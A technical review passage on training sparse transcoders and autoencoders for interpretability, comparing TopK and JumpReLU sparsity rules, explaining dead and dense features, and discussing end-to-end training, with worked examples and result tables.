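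With BatchTopK, whether a feature is active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so Bussmann and colleagues replace it with a fixed threshold after training. The threshold is the average, across batches, of the smallest activation that BatchTopK keeps. The result is a JumpReLU autoencoder with a single threshold for all features.

### One budget for all layers

In a cross-layer transcoder, the TopK rule also determines how the active features are divided among layers. Per-Layer TopK keeps the same number of features, k, in each layer. Zhuo and colleagues instead rank the features of all layers together and keep the K strongest on each token. They call this Cross-Layer TopK.

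A three-layer example shows the effect. Suppose that each layer has four candidate features on a token, with the scores below, and that the total budget is six:

| Layer | Scores | Kept with two per layer | Kept with one shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 3, 1, 1 | 9, 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 8, 7 | 8, 7, 6, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 4 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that each score is the length of the vector that the feature adds to its layer's output, that these vectors are perpendicular, and that each layer's four candidates together would reconstruct its output perfectly. A layer's squared error is then the sum of the squared scores that the rule discards. With two features per layer, the errors are 2, 61 and 2, totaling 65. With a shared budget, they are 11, 0 and 6, totaling 17, because the large improvement in the middle layer outweighs the slightly higher errors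 in the other two.

This ranking requires scores that are comparable between layers. Zhuo and colleagues first scale the MLP inputs and outputs of every layer to the same average length, since a layer with large outputs could otherwise take most of the budget. A feature's score is its activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors:

$$s_i^{\ell} = z_i^{\ell}\;\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$$

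The score therefore includes everything the feature writes to later layers, which favors early features. In a 36-layer model, a first-layer feature that writes a vector of length 1 to every layer has a joined length of √36 = 6, so its score is six times that of a last-layer feature with the same activation and a single decoder vector of length 1.

The shared budget also means that whether a feature at layer 3 is active can depend on how strong the features at layer 20 are. This isn't a problem for an attribution graph, because the researcher has already saved the MLP inputs of all layers from the original model. But in the plain replacement model, the inputs to layer 20 depend on what the transcoder writes at layer 3, so researchers can't apply the exact rule one layer at a time. They could reuse the selection from the original run or estimate fixed thresholds, but both would change the rule.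 Zhuo and colleagues do not report how often the plain replacement model predicts the same token as the original.

### The comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhuo and colleagues trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, one for each sparsity rule. Each CLT had 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.2 million in total, and trained on a 3.2-billion-token mixture of ordinary pre-training text, worked reasoning and instruction-following examples.

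The three TopK variants began with a budget of 3,600 active features per token, which the researchers lowered to 360 over the first quarter of training. The JumpReLU CLT had a quadratic penalty with a target of 360, and λ rose from 0 to 5 over the same period. The researchers measured L0 and FVU on text that they had not used for training, and computed the graph scores on 100 prompts, the same ones for every CLT. L0 counts all 36 layers:

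| Sparsity rule | L0 | FVU | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, after training | 289 | 29.04% | not given | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

A feature counts as dead here if it did not fire on the last 8.2 million training tokens or so.

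Cross-Layer TopK had the lowest error and the highest graph scores. Its cleanest comparison is with Per-Layer TopK, which had the same number of active features, almost the same share of dead features and identical training settings. Sharing the budget across layers lowered the FVU by 0.57 percentage points, or about 2% of the error, and raised the replacement score by 0.040 and the completeness score by 0.008.

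As in the comparison of CLTs and PLTs, small differences in completeness compound along a path. Per-Layer TopK has a completeness score of 0.894 and a replacement score of 0.577, which corresponds to a path of about 4.9 edges (0.894^4.9 ≈ 0.577). Over a path of the same length, Cross-Layer TopK's completeness score of 0.902 would give a replacement score of about 0.603 (0.902^4.9). By this rough calculation, the gap in completeness accounts for about two thirds of the difference in replacement score. Some of the rest may come from shorter paths, since the shared budget keeps more early features that write directly to late layers. Zhuo and colleagues did not report path lengths, so this is a guess.

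### Where the shared budget goes

With 10 active features in every layer, reconstruction is much harder in the middle of the model than at either end. The FVU of Per-Layer TopK is about 5–12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 and less than 4% in the last layer.

Cross-Layer TopK gives most of layers 10 to 22 between 12 and 14 features per token, with a maximum of 14.36 at layer 16. The last layer gets only 0.90. Across layers 5 to 27, a layer's number of features correlates strongly (0.85) with its FVU under Per-Layer TopK. This range excludes the first and last layers, which do not fit the pattern. Layer 3, for example, gets 13.8 features.

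Cross-Layer TopK reconstructs the first 27 layers better than Per-Layer TopK and the last nine worse. Its FVU is 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points lower in layers 15 to 19. The largest improvement is 2.0 points, at layer 1, and the largest increase in FVU is 2.2 points, at layer 35.

The losses matter to anyone studying what the late layers do. Several of the last layers get few features because earlier features already write to them, not because they are especially easy to reconstruct (their FVU is around 25% under Per-Layer TopK). A graph could then attribute a late step to an early feature, as with the shortcuts in the hand-built logic network. Zhuo and colleagues did not perturb the original model to check whether this happens.

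JumpReLU varied the number of features between layers even more, but its error was higher in every layer. The ability to use more features in some layers than in others therefore does not explain why TopK did better.

### Why BatchTopK got worse after training

During training, Cross-Layer BatchTopK had an FVU of 26.98%, slightly below that of Cross-Layer TopK. After the researchers replaced batch selection with fixed thresholds, the FVU rose to 29.04% and the average number of active features was 289 instead of 360.

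Zhuo and colleagues trace this to how they estimated the thresholds. For each feature, they took the smallest surviving activation in each training batch and averaged these values over the batches in which the feature fired. This overestimates the threshold for rare features. For example, if a feature fires once in each of three batches, with activations of 3, 6 and 9, its estimated threshold is 6, even if an activation of 2 would have been enough each time. An activation of 3, which passed during training, no longer passes afterward. A common feature fires many times per batch, so its smallest surviving activation is usually close to the true cutoff.

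Bussmann and colleagues' original method estimates a single threshold from the smallest activation that survives in the batch, across all features. That value is close to the batch's cutoff even if most features are rare. A single threshold on the scores might therefore have avoided much of the loss, so the result is evidence more against how the thresholds were estimated than against BatchTopK itself.

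BatchTopK's smaller number of active features explains only part of its higher error. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the budget of active features lowered the FVU by about 9%. By that trend, Cross-Layer TopK with 289 active features would have an FVU of about 27.9%, still more than a percentage point lower than BatchTopK's. The thresholds therefore also seem to remove the wrong features.

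The results during training suggest that letting the number of features vary between tokens adds little once it can vary between layers. But Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with unusually large activations, almost all of which were the first token of a text. Bussmann and colleagues found that start-of-text tokens were a clear case in which BatchTopK used fewer features, so discarding them may have reduced its advantage.

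### The faster training step

TopK also makes training easier to speed up. Sparse decoding uses only the 360 features active on a token, instead of all 1.2 million as in dense decoding. Because TopK fixes the number of active features in advance, the program does not have to handle lists of varying length.

Zhuo and colleagues reduced the time for a training step on 128 GPUs from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. At 8,192 tokens per step, training on 3.2 billion tokens requires about 390,000 steps, which would take about 39 hours instead of 111, ignoring other delays.

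The 2.9-fold speedup is relative to a CLT that used ordinary dense decoding and split both encoder and decoder among the GPUs by feature, so it does not mean that TopK trains 2.9 times faster than JumpReLU. Much of the gain came from splitting the decoder by output dimension instead and exchanging only the active features between GPUs. With these changes alone, still with dense multiplication, a step took 0.55 seconds.

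Sparse decoding also works with JumpReLU. The *CLT-Forge* library of Draye and colleagues monitors L0 during training and switches to sparse decoding once L0 is low enough for this to save time. In their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, L0 had fallen below 100 after a third of the training. TopK needs no monitoring and is sparse earlier in training, but its speedup over JumpReLU for the whole training run is probably much smaller than 2.9 times.

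JumpReLU's straight-through estimator can give nonzero gradients to inactive features whose pre-activations are just below the threshold. A sparse backward pass that skips all inactive features would lose these gradients. Ameisen and colleagues thought this might not matter but had not tested it.

### Was the comparison fair to JumpReLU?

JumpReLU had an advantage in this comparison because its L0 was higher, with 26% more active features than Cross-Layer TopK. By the same trend as before, Cross-Layer TopK would reach an FVU of about 26.3% with 452 active features. The difference at equal L0 would therefore be almost 6 percentage points instead of 5.

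JumpReLU came second in both columns, but this is weak evidence about the quality of its features because a higher L0 tends to raise the graph scores. Cross-Layer TopK scored higher than JumpReLU despite having fewer active features, so the result supports the shared budget more strongly than the raw scores alone would.

The dead features are a more serious problem for the comparison. JumpReLU lost 41.2% of its features, leaving about 19,000 per layer, compared with almost 32,000 for Cross-Layer TopK. Zhuo and colleagues found that training was sensitive to λ, and that many features died if L0 fell too quickly. They tuned λ to slow the decline, but evidently many features still died.

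Having fewer working features would raise the error under any sparsity rule. Zhuo and colleagues also trained Cross-Layer TopK with fewer features, and each halving raised the FVU by roughly 12%. At that rate, Cross-Layer TopK would have an FVU of about 28.5% at an L0 of 452 if it had as many working features as the JumpReLU CLT. JumpReLU's FVU was 32.17%, so dead features probably explain some of the difference but not all of it. This estimate treats a CLT that lost features during training like one that was small from the start, so it may overstate or understate the effect of dead features.

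The experiment also tested only one version of JumpReLU. It used the quadratic penalty rather than Anthropic's tanh penalty, and its straight-through window was 1.0 wide around thresholds that started at about 0.03. Every pre-activation within 0.5 of a threshold could therefore affect that threshold. Zhuo and colleagues do not report trying other widths or penalties. They could also have aimed for fewer than 360 features, so that the penalty would stall closer to the L0 they wanted.

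Finally, they trained one CLT for each rule and reported no error bars. The completeness scores all lie between 0.889 and 0.902, so the differences could come from the choice of prompts or from random variation in training. The difference of 0.040 in replacement score between the two TopK rules is more convincing. If the differences on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.1, their average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of 0.01. That would make the 0.040 gap clear, but not the 0.012 gap between JumpReLU and Per-Layer TopK. The actual standard deviation is unknown, and this calculation does not cover differences between training runs.

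### Evidence in favor of JumpReLU

Ameisen and colleagues instead found that, for their CLTs, JumpReLU with the tanh penalty "modestly" outperformed other methods on reconstruction error at a given L0. This is weaker evidence than a published comparison because they give no figures, don't list the alternatives, and suspect that other combinations could do about as well. Still, it shows that an experienced group had no reason to abandon JumpReLU, and it covers the tanh penalty, which Zhuo and colleagues left out.

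Sparse autoencoders provide more detailed evidence. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 features on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens. They measured how much the model's predictions worsened when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations. At a given L0, JumpReLU did as well as TopK or slightly better. Five people rated a sample of features from both types and found them about equally interpretable.

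Both types also had few dead features, and JumpReLU did not need an auxiliary loss for this. The 41% of features that died in the Qwen3 experiment are therefore not typical of JumpReLU. However, a CLT is harder to train than a single-layer autoencoder, so the same settings might not work for both.

Bussmann and colleagues got mixed results when they compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU autoencoders. On GPT-2, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level tested and did less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had lower reconstruction error, but it preserved the predictions better only with 16 active features per token, not with 32 or 64. They trained on 1 billion tokens, an eighth as many as Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, so training length may have affected the results. They also criticize the earlier JumpReLU study for comparing autoencoders with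 clearly different L0 values. In each of these studies, the rule being introduced did best or close to best, which may partly reflect how much effort went into tuning it.

### Results from vision transformers

Chatzoudis and colleagues compared sparsity rules for CLTs on two versions of CLIP's vision transformer, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which divide an image into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. They tested JumpReLU, ordinary TopK, and a version of TopK that keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so activations can also be negative. Both TopK versions kept 128 features per layer.

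The table shows how often the model chose the right label after the researchers had replaced all twelve MLPs for all tokens:

| Model and dataset | Original model | JumpReLU | TopK | Absolute-value TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 49.4% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| ViT-B/32, COCO | 43.1% | 38.6% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 71.6% | 68.9% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 62.5% | 58.8% | 56.7% |
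| ViT-B/16, COCO | 43.6% | 43.0% | 42.1% | 34.2% |

JumpReLU did better than ordinary TopK in three of the five cases, by 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points, and worse in the other two, by 0.5 and 1.7 points. Absolute-value TopK was best on COCO with the larger patches, but lost more than 20 points on ImageNet-100.

The choice mattered much less when the researchers replaced only the last five layers. JumpReLU and ordinary TopK then differed by at most 0.7 points in these five cases. Absolute-value TopK raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32 from 61.7% to 62.9%. This increase may be useful for classification, but it also means the transcoder doesn't imitate the model exactly.

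These results have the same weakness as the language-model comparison. Setting k to 128 fixes the sparsity of the TopK versions but not of JumpReLU, so JumpReLU's lead could come from having more active features. All three rules also used the same learning rate and training length, which may have suited one of them better. The experiment is good evidence that neither rule is better for every model and dataset, but weak evidence about which is better at equal sparsity.

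### A test with known features

None of these experiments can show whether a rule finds the features the model actually uses, because nobody knows what those are. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a language model whose features are known. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK rule inside the model allows only eight to be active on each token.

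This forces the neurons to specialize. They scored 87% on an automated interpretability test where guessing would give 50%. The neurons of an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well scored 61%. The specialized neurons can therefore serve as the true features that a transcoder should recover.

The researchers trained transcoders with 8,192 features on the middle layer. For each neuron, they found the transcoder feature whose decoder vector was closest to the vector that the neuron writes, and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for the vectors that the neurons and features read:

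| Sparsity rule | Active features | Normalized error | Similarity of input vectors | Similarity of output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4 | 0.024 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| TopK | 8 | 0.009 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| TopK | 16 | 0.007 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| BatchTopK | 8 on average | 0.010 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 8 | 0.036 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Matryoshka transcoders train nested groups of features, so that a small group has to reconstruct the output on its own before larger groups add detail. Here they recovered the neurons less well than the other transcoders.

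TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally good. The test favors TopK, since the model's own MLP uses the same rule with the same number of active units. Even so, the average similarity of output vectors was only about 0.7. The transcoder's error was below 1%, so a transcoder can evidently reproduce an MLP very closely without finding its exact units. Sparse autoencoders did worse, with an output vector similarity of 0.46 at the same sparsity.

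Korznikov and colleagues trained each transcoder with three random seeds, and the error varied by about 5% between seeds. Zhuo and colleagues' two TopK rules differed in error by only 2%. The models are too different to compare these figures directly, but establishing a 2% difference would take repeated runs. The testbed also did not include JumpReLU or cross-layer transcoders, so it can't yet show whether JumpReLU or TopK comes closer to a model's true features.

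## Why do some features never fire and others fire on almost every token?

A feature that stops firing gets almost no gradient, so ordinary training can't make it fire again. Dense features persist because they reduce the reconstruction error on almost every token, and the usual sparsity methods penalize them no more per firing than any other feature. Researchers have several ways to stop features from becoming inactive, but they disagree about whether dense features are a training flaw or reflect something real in the model.

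### How a feature dies

Training adjusts a feature's encoder vector w using the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_{\text{tokens}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial u}\,x$$

where u is the feature's pre-activation and z its activation. If u is below the threshold or outside the top k, a small change in u leaves z at zero, so the middle factor is zero. The gradient of the decoder vector is proportional to z and is therefore also zero. With JumpReLU, tokens on which u is just below the threshold can still move the threshold, but a feature that is far below it on every token gets nothing from the reconstruction loss.

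A sparsity penalty that rises too quickly can make many features stop firing. As described above, training raises a JumpReLU threshold when λ exceeds R, the increase in error from switching the feature off. Suppose R is 0.05 early in training, when the decoder vector is still close to random, and would grow to 0.5 once the feature has learned a concept. If λ reaches 0.3 at the start, the threshold rises until the feature never fires. If λ rises more slowly than R, the feature keeps firing. This may be why Zhuo and colleagues had to tune λ so carefully, but they don't report how many features stop firing under different schedules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that once some features have captured the common patterns, there may be little left for the others to improve.

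Features can also be dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the pre-activation into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

$$u = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average input. If μ is large compared with the variation around it, features that point away from μ never fire, and features that point along it fire on everything. The same offset can therefore produce both dead and dense features. Let γ be the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The expected share of randomly initialized ReLU features that fire on none of 100,000 tokens is then

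$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1, this is about one feature in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, it is 39%. TopK makes matters worse because features also have to compete. On AlphaFold3, 98% of TopK features were dead at the start, and subtracting μ from the inputs reduced this to less than 5%.

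This cause probably matters less in language models, since Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried, though they did not test transcoders. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, build a similar correction into their transcoders by choosing initial encoder biases that cancel the average pre-activation.

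### What counts as dead

Zhuo and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired for 250 optimizer steps of 32,768 tokens each, or about 8.2 million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests a firing rate below 0.01% as one possible cutoff. A feature that fires once per million tokens would almost always be alive by the first definition and dead by the second.

The difference is large for wide transcoders. With 360 of 1.2 million features active on each token, the average feature fires on only 0.03% of tokens, so many useful features could fall below the 0.01% cutoff. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that features it had counted as dead over 1 million samples still fired occasionally, so death rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Lindsey and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of how often each feature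 fires, rather than when it last fired, because this gives earlier warning of problems.

### Keeping features alive

One remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to predict the error left by the live ones. In the version that Zhuo and colleagues adapted for CLTs, a second TopK step selects the K highest-scoring dead features across all layers. If b contains their pre-activations, the loss is

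$$L_{aux} = \sum_{\ell} \|e^{\ell} - \hat{e}^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad \hat{e}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,b^{\ell'}$$

where e^ℓ is the reconstruction error at layer ℓ. They multiply this loss by 1/32 and add it to the reconstruction loss. Suppose the live features leave an error of 2 along some direction, and a dead feature with a pre-activation of 0.5 has a decoder vector of length 1 in that direction. The auxiliary loss is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25, and training lowers it by raising the pre-activation. This may bring the feature back into the top K.

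The auxiliary loss works less well on features whose pre-activations are always negative. Simon and colleagues found that it sped up the recovery of features whose pre-activations had been too small to rank in the top k, but not of features whose pre-activations were kept below zero by a large offset. In their worst cases, at least 75% of features stayed dead.

For JumpReLU, Anthropic described a different remedy in its *Circuits Updates* of January 2025. The pre-activation loss penalizes every inactive feature in proportion to its distance from the threshold:

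$$L_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - u_i)\,\|W_{dec,i}\|$$

The published formula uses the feature's activation instead of the pre-activation u. But an inactive feature's activation is always zero, so only the pre-activation gives the gradient that Anthropic describes. If θ is 0.1, u is −0.9 and the decoder vector has a length of 1, the penalty is λ_P. Anthropic sets λ_P to only 0.000003 because the penalty applies whenever a feature is inactive, which is on nearly every token.

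Anthropic calls this loss "extremely helpful" against dead features but gives no figures. Lindsey and colleagues warn that it can keep features alive that contribute nothing meaningful, so having fewer dead features doesn't prove that a transcoder is better. The loss also doesn't always prevent dead features. Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU CLT used it with the same coefficient and still lost 41% of its features.

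Most groups also tighten sparsity gradually, though at different speeds:

| Group | What changes | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | λ rises from zero | All of training |
| McDougall and colleagues | λ rises from zero | First 50,000 steps |
| Zhuo and colleagues, JumpReLU | λ rises from zero to 5 | First quarter of training |
| Zhuo and colleagues, TopK | K falls from 3,600 to 360 | First quarter of training |

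The average feature fires ten times as often with K at 3,600 as with K at 360. It therefore receives a gradient ten times as often, which gives it more chances to learn something useful before competition increases.

Initialization determines how far training has to reduce the number of features that fire on each token. Anthropic sets each feature's encoder bias so that about 10,000 features fire on each token at the start, and considers this important for avoiding dead features. Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs have no biases. A rough calculation from their random weights and starting thresholds suggests that nearly half of the JumpReLU CLT's 1.2 million features fired on each token at first. Training would then have had to reduce that number from more than 500,000 to a few hundred. This may have contributed to the many dead features, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

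An outside trial supports Anthropic's recipe as a whole. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that L0 responded to the penalty as expected and that training needed far fewer tokens than with the original JumpReLU method. But it gives no counts of dead features.

Work on autoencoders offers two other approaches. Resampling gives dead features new weights at regular intervals, based on inputs the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the weights during training to keep features from dying. On one layer each of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this left almost no dead features, without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

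### Why a few dense features cost so little

An L0 penalty depends on the total number of firings, regardless of how they are distributed among features. A dense feature that fires on every token adds as much to the penalty as 10,000 features that each fire on one token in 10,000. Training keeps the dense feature if it reduces the error enough each time it fires. If L0 is 100, ten features that are always on account for only a tenth of it. The same is true of TopK, where a dense feature takes one of the k places on each token.

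Dense features often come in pairs, because a signal that can be positive or negative requires two features unless a skip matrix represents it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found such pairs in both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner that read and wrote in nearly the opposite direction.

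For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on features with high firing rates. It uses the same straight-through estimator as the L0 penalty, because a feature's firing rate is its average contribution to L0 over a batch. They don't give the formula, but one such penalty would be the sum of the squared firing rates. A feature that fires on 50% of tokens would then add 0.5² = 0.25 to the penalty, while five features that fire on 10% each would add a total of 5 × 0.1² = 0.05. An L0 penalty would be the same in both cases.

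*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* used an aggressive version of its penalty to eliminate all features that fired on more than 10% of tokens in autoencoders on the residual stream. In these autoencoders, frequent features were also slightly less interpretable than rare ones. A commenter on the paper objected that frequent features might be the basis directions of something the model represents on most tokens. If so, splitting them into rarer features could raise interpretability scores while describing the model less accurately.

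### Binary features

Quirke and colleagues found that changing how much information a feature can carry affected the number of dense features. Many ordinary features are easy to interpret when strongly active but not when weakly active, so they trained skip transcoders whose activations can only be 0 or 1. They compared these with ordinary TopK skip transcoders on SmolLM2-135M.

An automated interpretability test scored 100 features from each of four layers. The score, F1, combines the share of the rating model's predicted firings that were correct with the share of actual firings that it predicted.

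Binary transcoders did as well as ordinary ones or better in all layers and at every sparsity level tested when every feature counted equally, but they often did worse when features were weighted by how often they fired. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens and had no recognizable meaning, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%.

A few dense features can greatly lower the average score when features are weighted by how often they fire, even if most features score well. Suppose nine features score 0.9 and each fire on 1% of tokens, while a tenth scores 0.5 and fires on 50%. The plain average is 0.86, but the weighted average is 0.56. The weighted average is arguably the better guide to reading attribution graphs, because people encounter features in proportion to how often they fire.

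Quirke and colleagues suggest that information usually carried by weak activations moved into the dense features. This remains a hypothesis, but the comparison shows that the training method can change the number of dense features even when the underlying model is the same. Both types of transcoder had a skip matrix, so the skip can't explain the difference.

They also grouped features by interpretability score, with about the same number of firings in each group, and removed one group at a time. Removing each group had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions, except for two groups with very high scores, which had a larger effect. A low score is therefore not a good reason to ignore a dense feature.

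### Are dense features real?

The best evidence that dense features reflect something in the model is a retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues. They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on the result. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse features, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. Longer training also did not reduce the number of dense features.

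Some of the dense features also had identifiable roles. They tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, distinguished content words such as nouns and verbs from other words, or promoted next tokens that begin with a certain letter. It makes sense for a model to represent some of this information on every token. For example, it needs the distance from the start of the sentence to predict a period.

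However, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Their retraining experiment does not rule this out, because removing the directions of such a mixture would also remove the dense features that represent it. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but different features within it.

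The subspace may therefore be real while the individual features are partly arbitrary. If a model represents two quantities on every token, a transcoder can reconstruct them equally well with one feature for their sum and another for their difference, and neither feature would correspond to one of the original quantities. All this evidence comes from autoencoders on the residual stream, so it may not apply fully to transcoders, which predict only MLP outputs.

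### Effects on attribution graphs

Dead features never appear in a graph, so the harm they do is indirect. If the dead features in Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU CLT were spread evenly over the layers, about 39 billion of its 94 billion parameters did nothing. Fewer working features should also mean larger error nodes, but this is an inference.

Dense features add nodes to almost every graph. If firings were independent between tokens, a feature that fires on half of all tokens would appear in 99.9% of graphs for ten-token prompts, usually with several nodes, while one that fires on 0.03% of tokens would appear in 0.3%. Dense features probably also carry much of the influence, since they account for signals present throughout the text, but no one appears to have published a measurement of their share.

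Features that fire on almost every token are hard to label because some change their meaning from text to text. Sun and colleagues found a pair that distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They strengthened such features and had a language model judge which of the pair's meanings the output matched. The model could usually tell when it saw examples from the same text, but with examples from other texts, it found the match unclear in 53–80% of cases for the pairs that responded best. A label based on a feature's top examples could therefore be wrong for the prompt being traced.

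A graph can also miss what a dense feature does. Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense features that affected how certain the model was of its next token, but freezing the normalization factor substantially reduced the effect. Attribution graphs also freeze these factors, so they would probably show little of this effect.

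## What changes when the training target is more than each layer's output?

Training on the model's final prediction, known as end-to-end training, preserves the model's behavior with fewer active features. However, it lets a sparse dictionary (an autoencoder or transcoder) reach the right prediction through different steps than the original model. Most of the evidence comes from autoencoders. Researchers have trained a few transcoders this way, but no one appears to have published replacement or completeness scores for them.

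### Errors that build up between layers

When the replacement model runs, each encoder reads activations altered by earlier transcoders' errors instead of the original activations it was trained on. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and should have a pre-activation of 1.1. If earlier errors lower this to 0.9, the feature switches off, and its entire contribution is missing from the next layer's input. The error in each transcoder's output therefore comes from both its own approximation and the errors in its input.

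Such compounding probably helps explain the 50% match rate of Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives another example from a model that identifies cell types. Replacing all its MLPs with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. The transcoders avoided about 79% of the increase caused by removing the MLPs, but the loss still nearly doubled. The effect was mild in the image generator that *DifFRACT* studied, where replacing all 32 MLPs without error terms still gave qualitatively the same images.

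An attribution graph mostly avoids this problem because its encoders read the original model's activations and its error nodes correct every layer's output. A transcoder that works better in the running replacement model therefore doesn't necessarily give a better graph.

### Training on the final prediction

The usual squared error weights all directions in a layer's output equally, even if some of them don't affect later layers. Suppose an output varies along two directions, with a variance of 10 along one that has no effect on later layers and a variance of 1 along another that determines the next word. A dictionary with room for only one feature would minimize squared error by representing the direction that has no effect.

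To avoid this, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on the model's prediction. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model without changing its weights, and minimized

$$L_{e2e} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\,y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

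Here y and ŷ are the next-token probabilities of the original and the modified model. The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The last term is the usual sparsity penalty.

This loss does not constrain what happens between the autoencoder and the output. The reconstruction could, for example, trigger a mechanism in a later layer that the original model doesn't use on that text. Braun and colleagues therefore also tested a loss that compares the activations at all later layers:

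$$L_{e2e+ds} = L_{e2e} + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \|\hat{a}^{k} - a^{k}\|^2$$

where ℓ is the layer with the autoencoder, L is the number of layers, and a^k and â^k are the activations at layer k in the original and the modified model. Neither loss penalizes the reconstruction error at layer ℓ itself.

They compared three autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 that did similar damage to its predictions:

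| Training loss | L0 | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The prediction loss is cross-entropy, so an increase of 0.145 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 13%. The ordinary autoencoder needed about twice as many active features as the others, or more. Giving it twice the training data or a larger dictionary made no noticeable difference. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

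The autoencoder trained only on KL divergence had much larger errors at every later layer, although its predictions were just as good. Its features also differed considerably between training runs with different random seeds. This suggests that many different sets of features can produce the same predictions.

When the loss included the later layers, errors at late layers fell to about the level of the ordinary autoencoder's, and the features became consistent between seeds. Automated interpretability scores were no worse than those of ordinary autoencoders at a similar L0. But similar activations at later layers are only indirect evidence that the model takes the same steps. The experiments also inserted one autoencoder at a time, so they did not test how errors build up across many dictionaries.

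### A short finetune at the end

Full end-to-end training takes more compute than ordinary training, mainly because every training step has to run the language model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that it takes about four times as much. End-to-end training also prevents researchers from storing activations for reuse or shuffling tokens from different texts, which usually helps training.

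Karvonen instead trained autoencoders on squared error for 475 million tokens and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The factor α is recalculated for each batch so that both terms have the same weight. For example, if the squared error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.5, α is 200, and each term contributes 50 after the sum is halved. Because the total stays on the scale of the original squared error, researchers don't need to retune the sparsity penalty from scratch.

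The short finetune reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or outperformed full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, in about half the time. With only 20 active features, it did worse and had not fully converged.

Finetuning seems to correct a simple error. A very limited (rank-2) change to the autoencoder's weights gave more than half the benefit, and adding other corrections after finetuning hardly helped. If the same is true of transcoders, a short finetune might improve them without replacing most of their features. Karvonen did not test transcoders or circuits, but expected the method to improve replacement models and attribution-based analyses.

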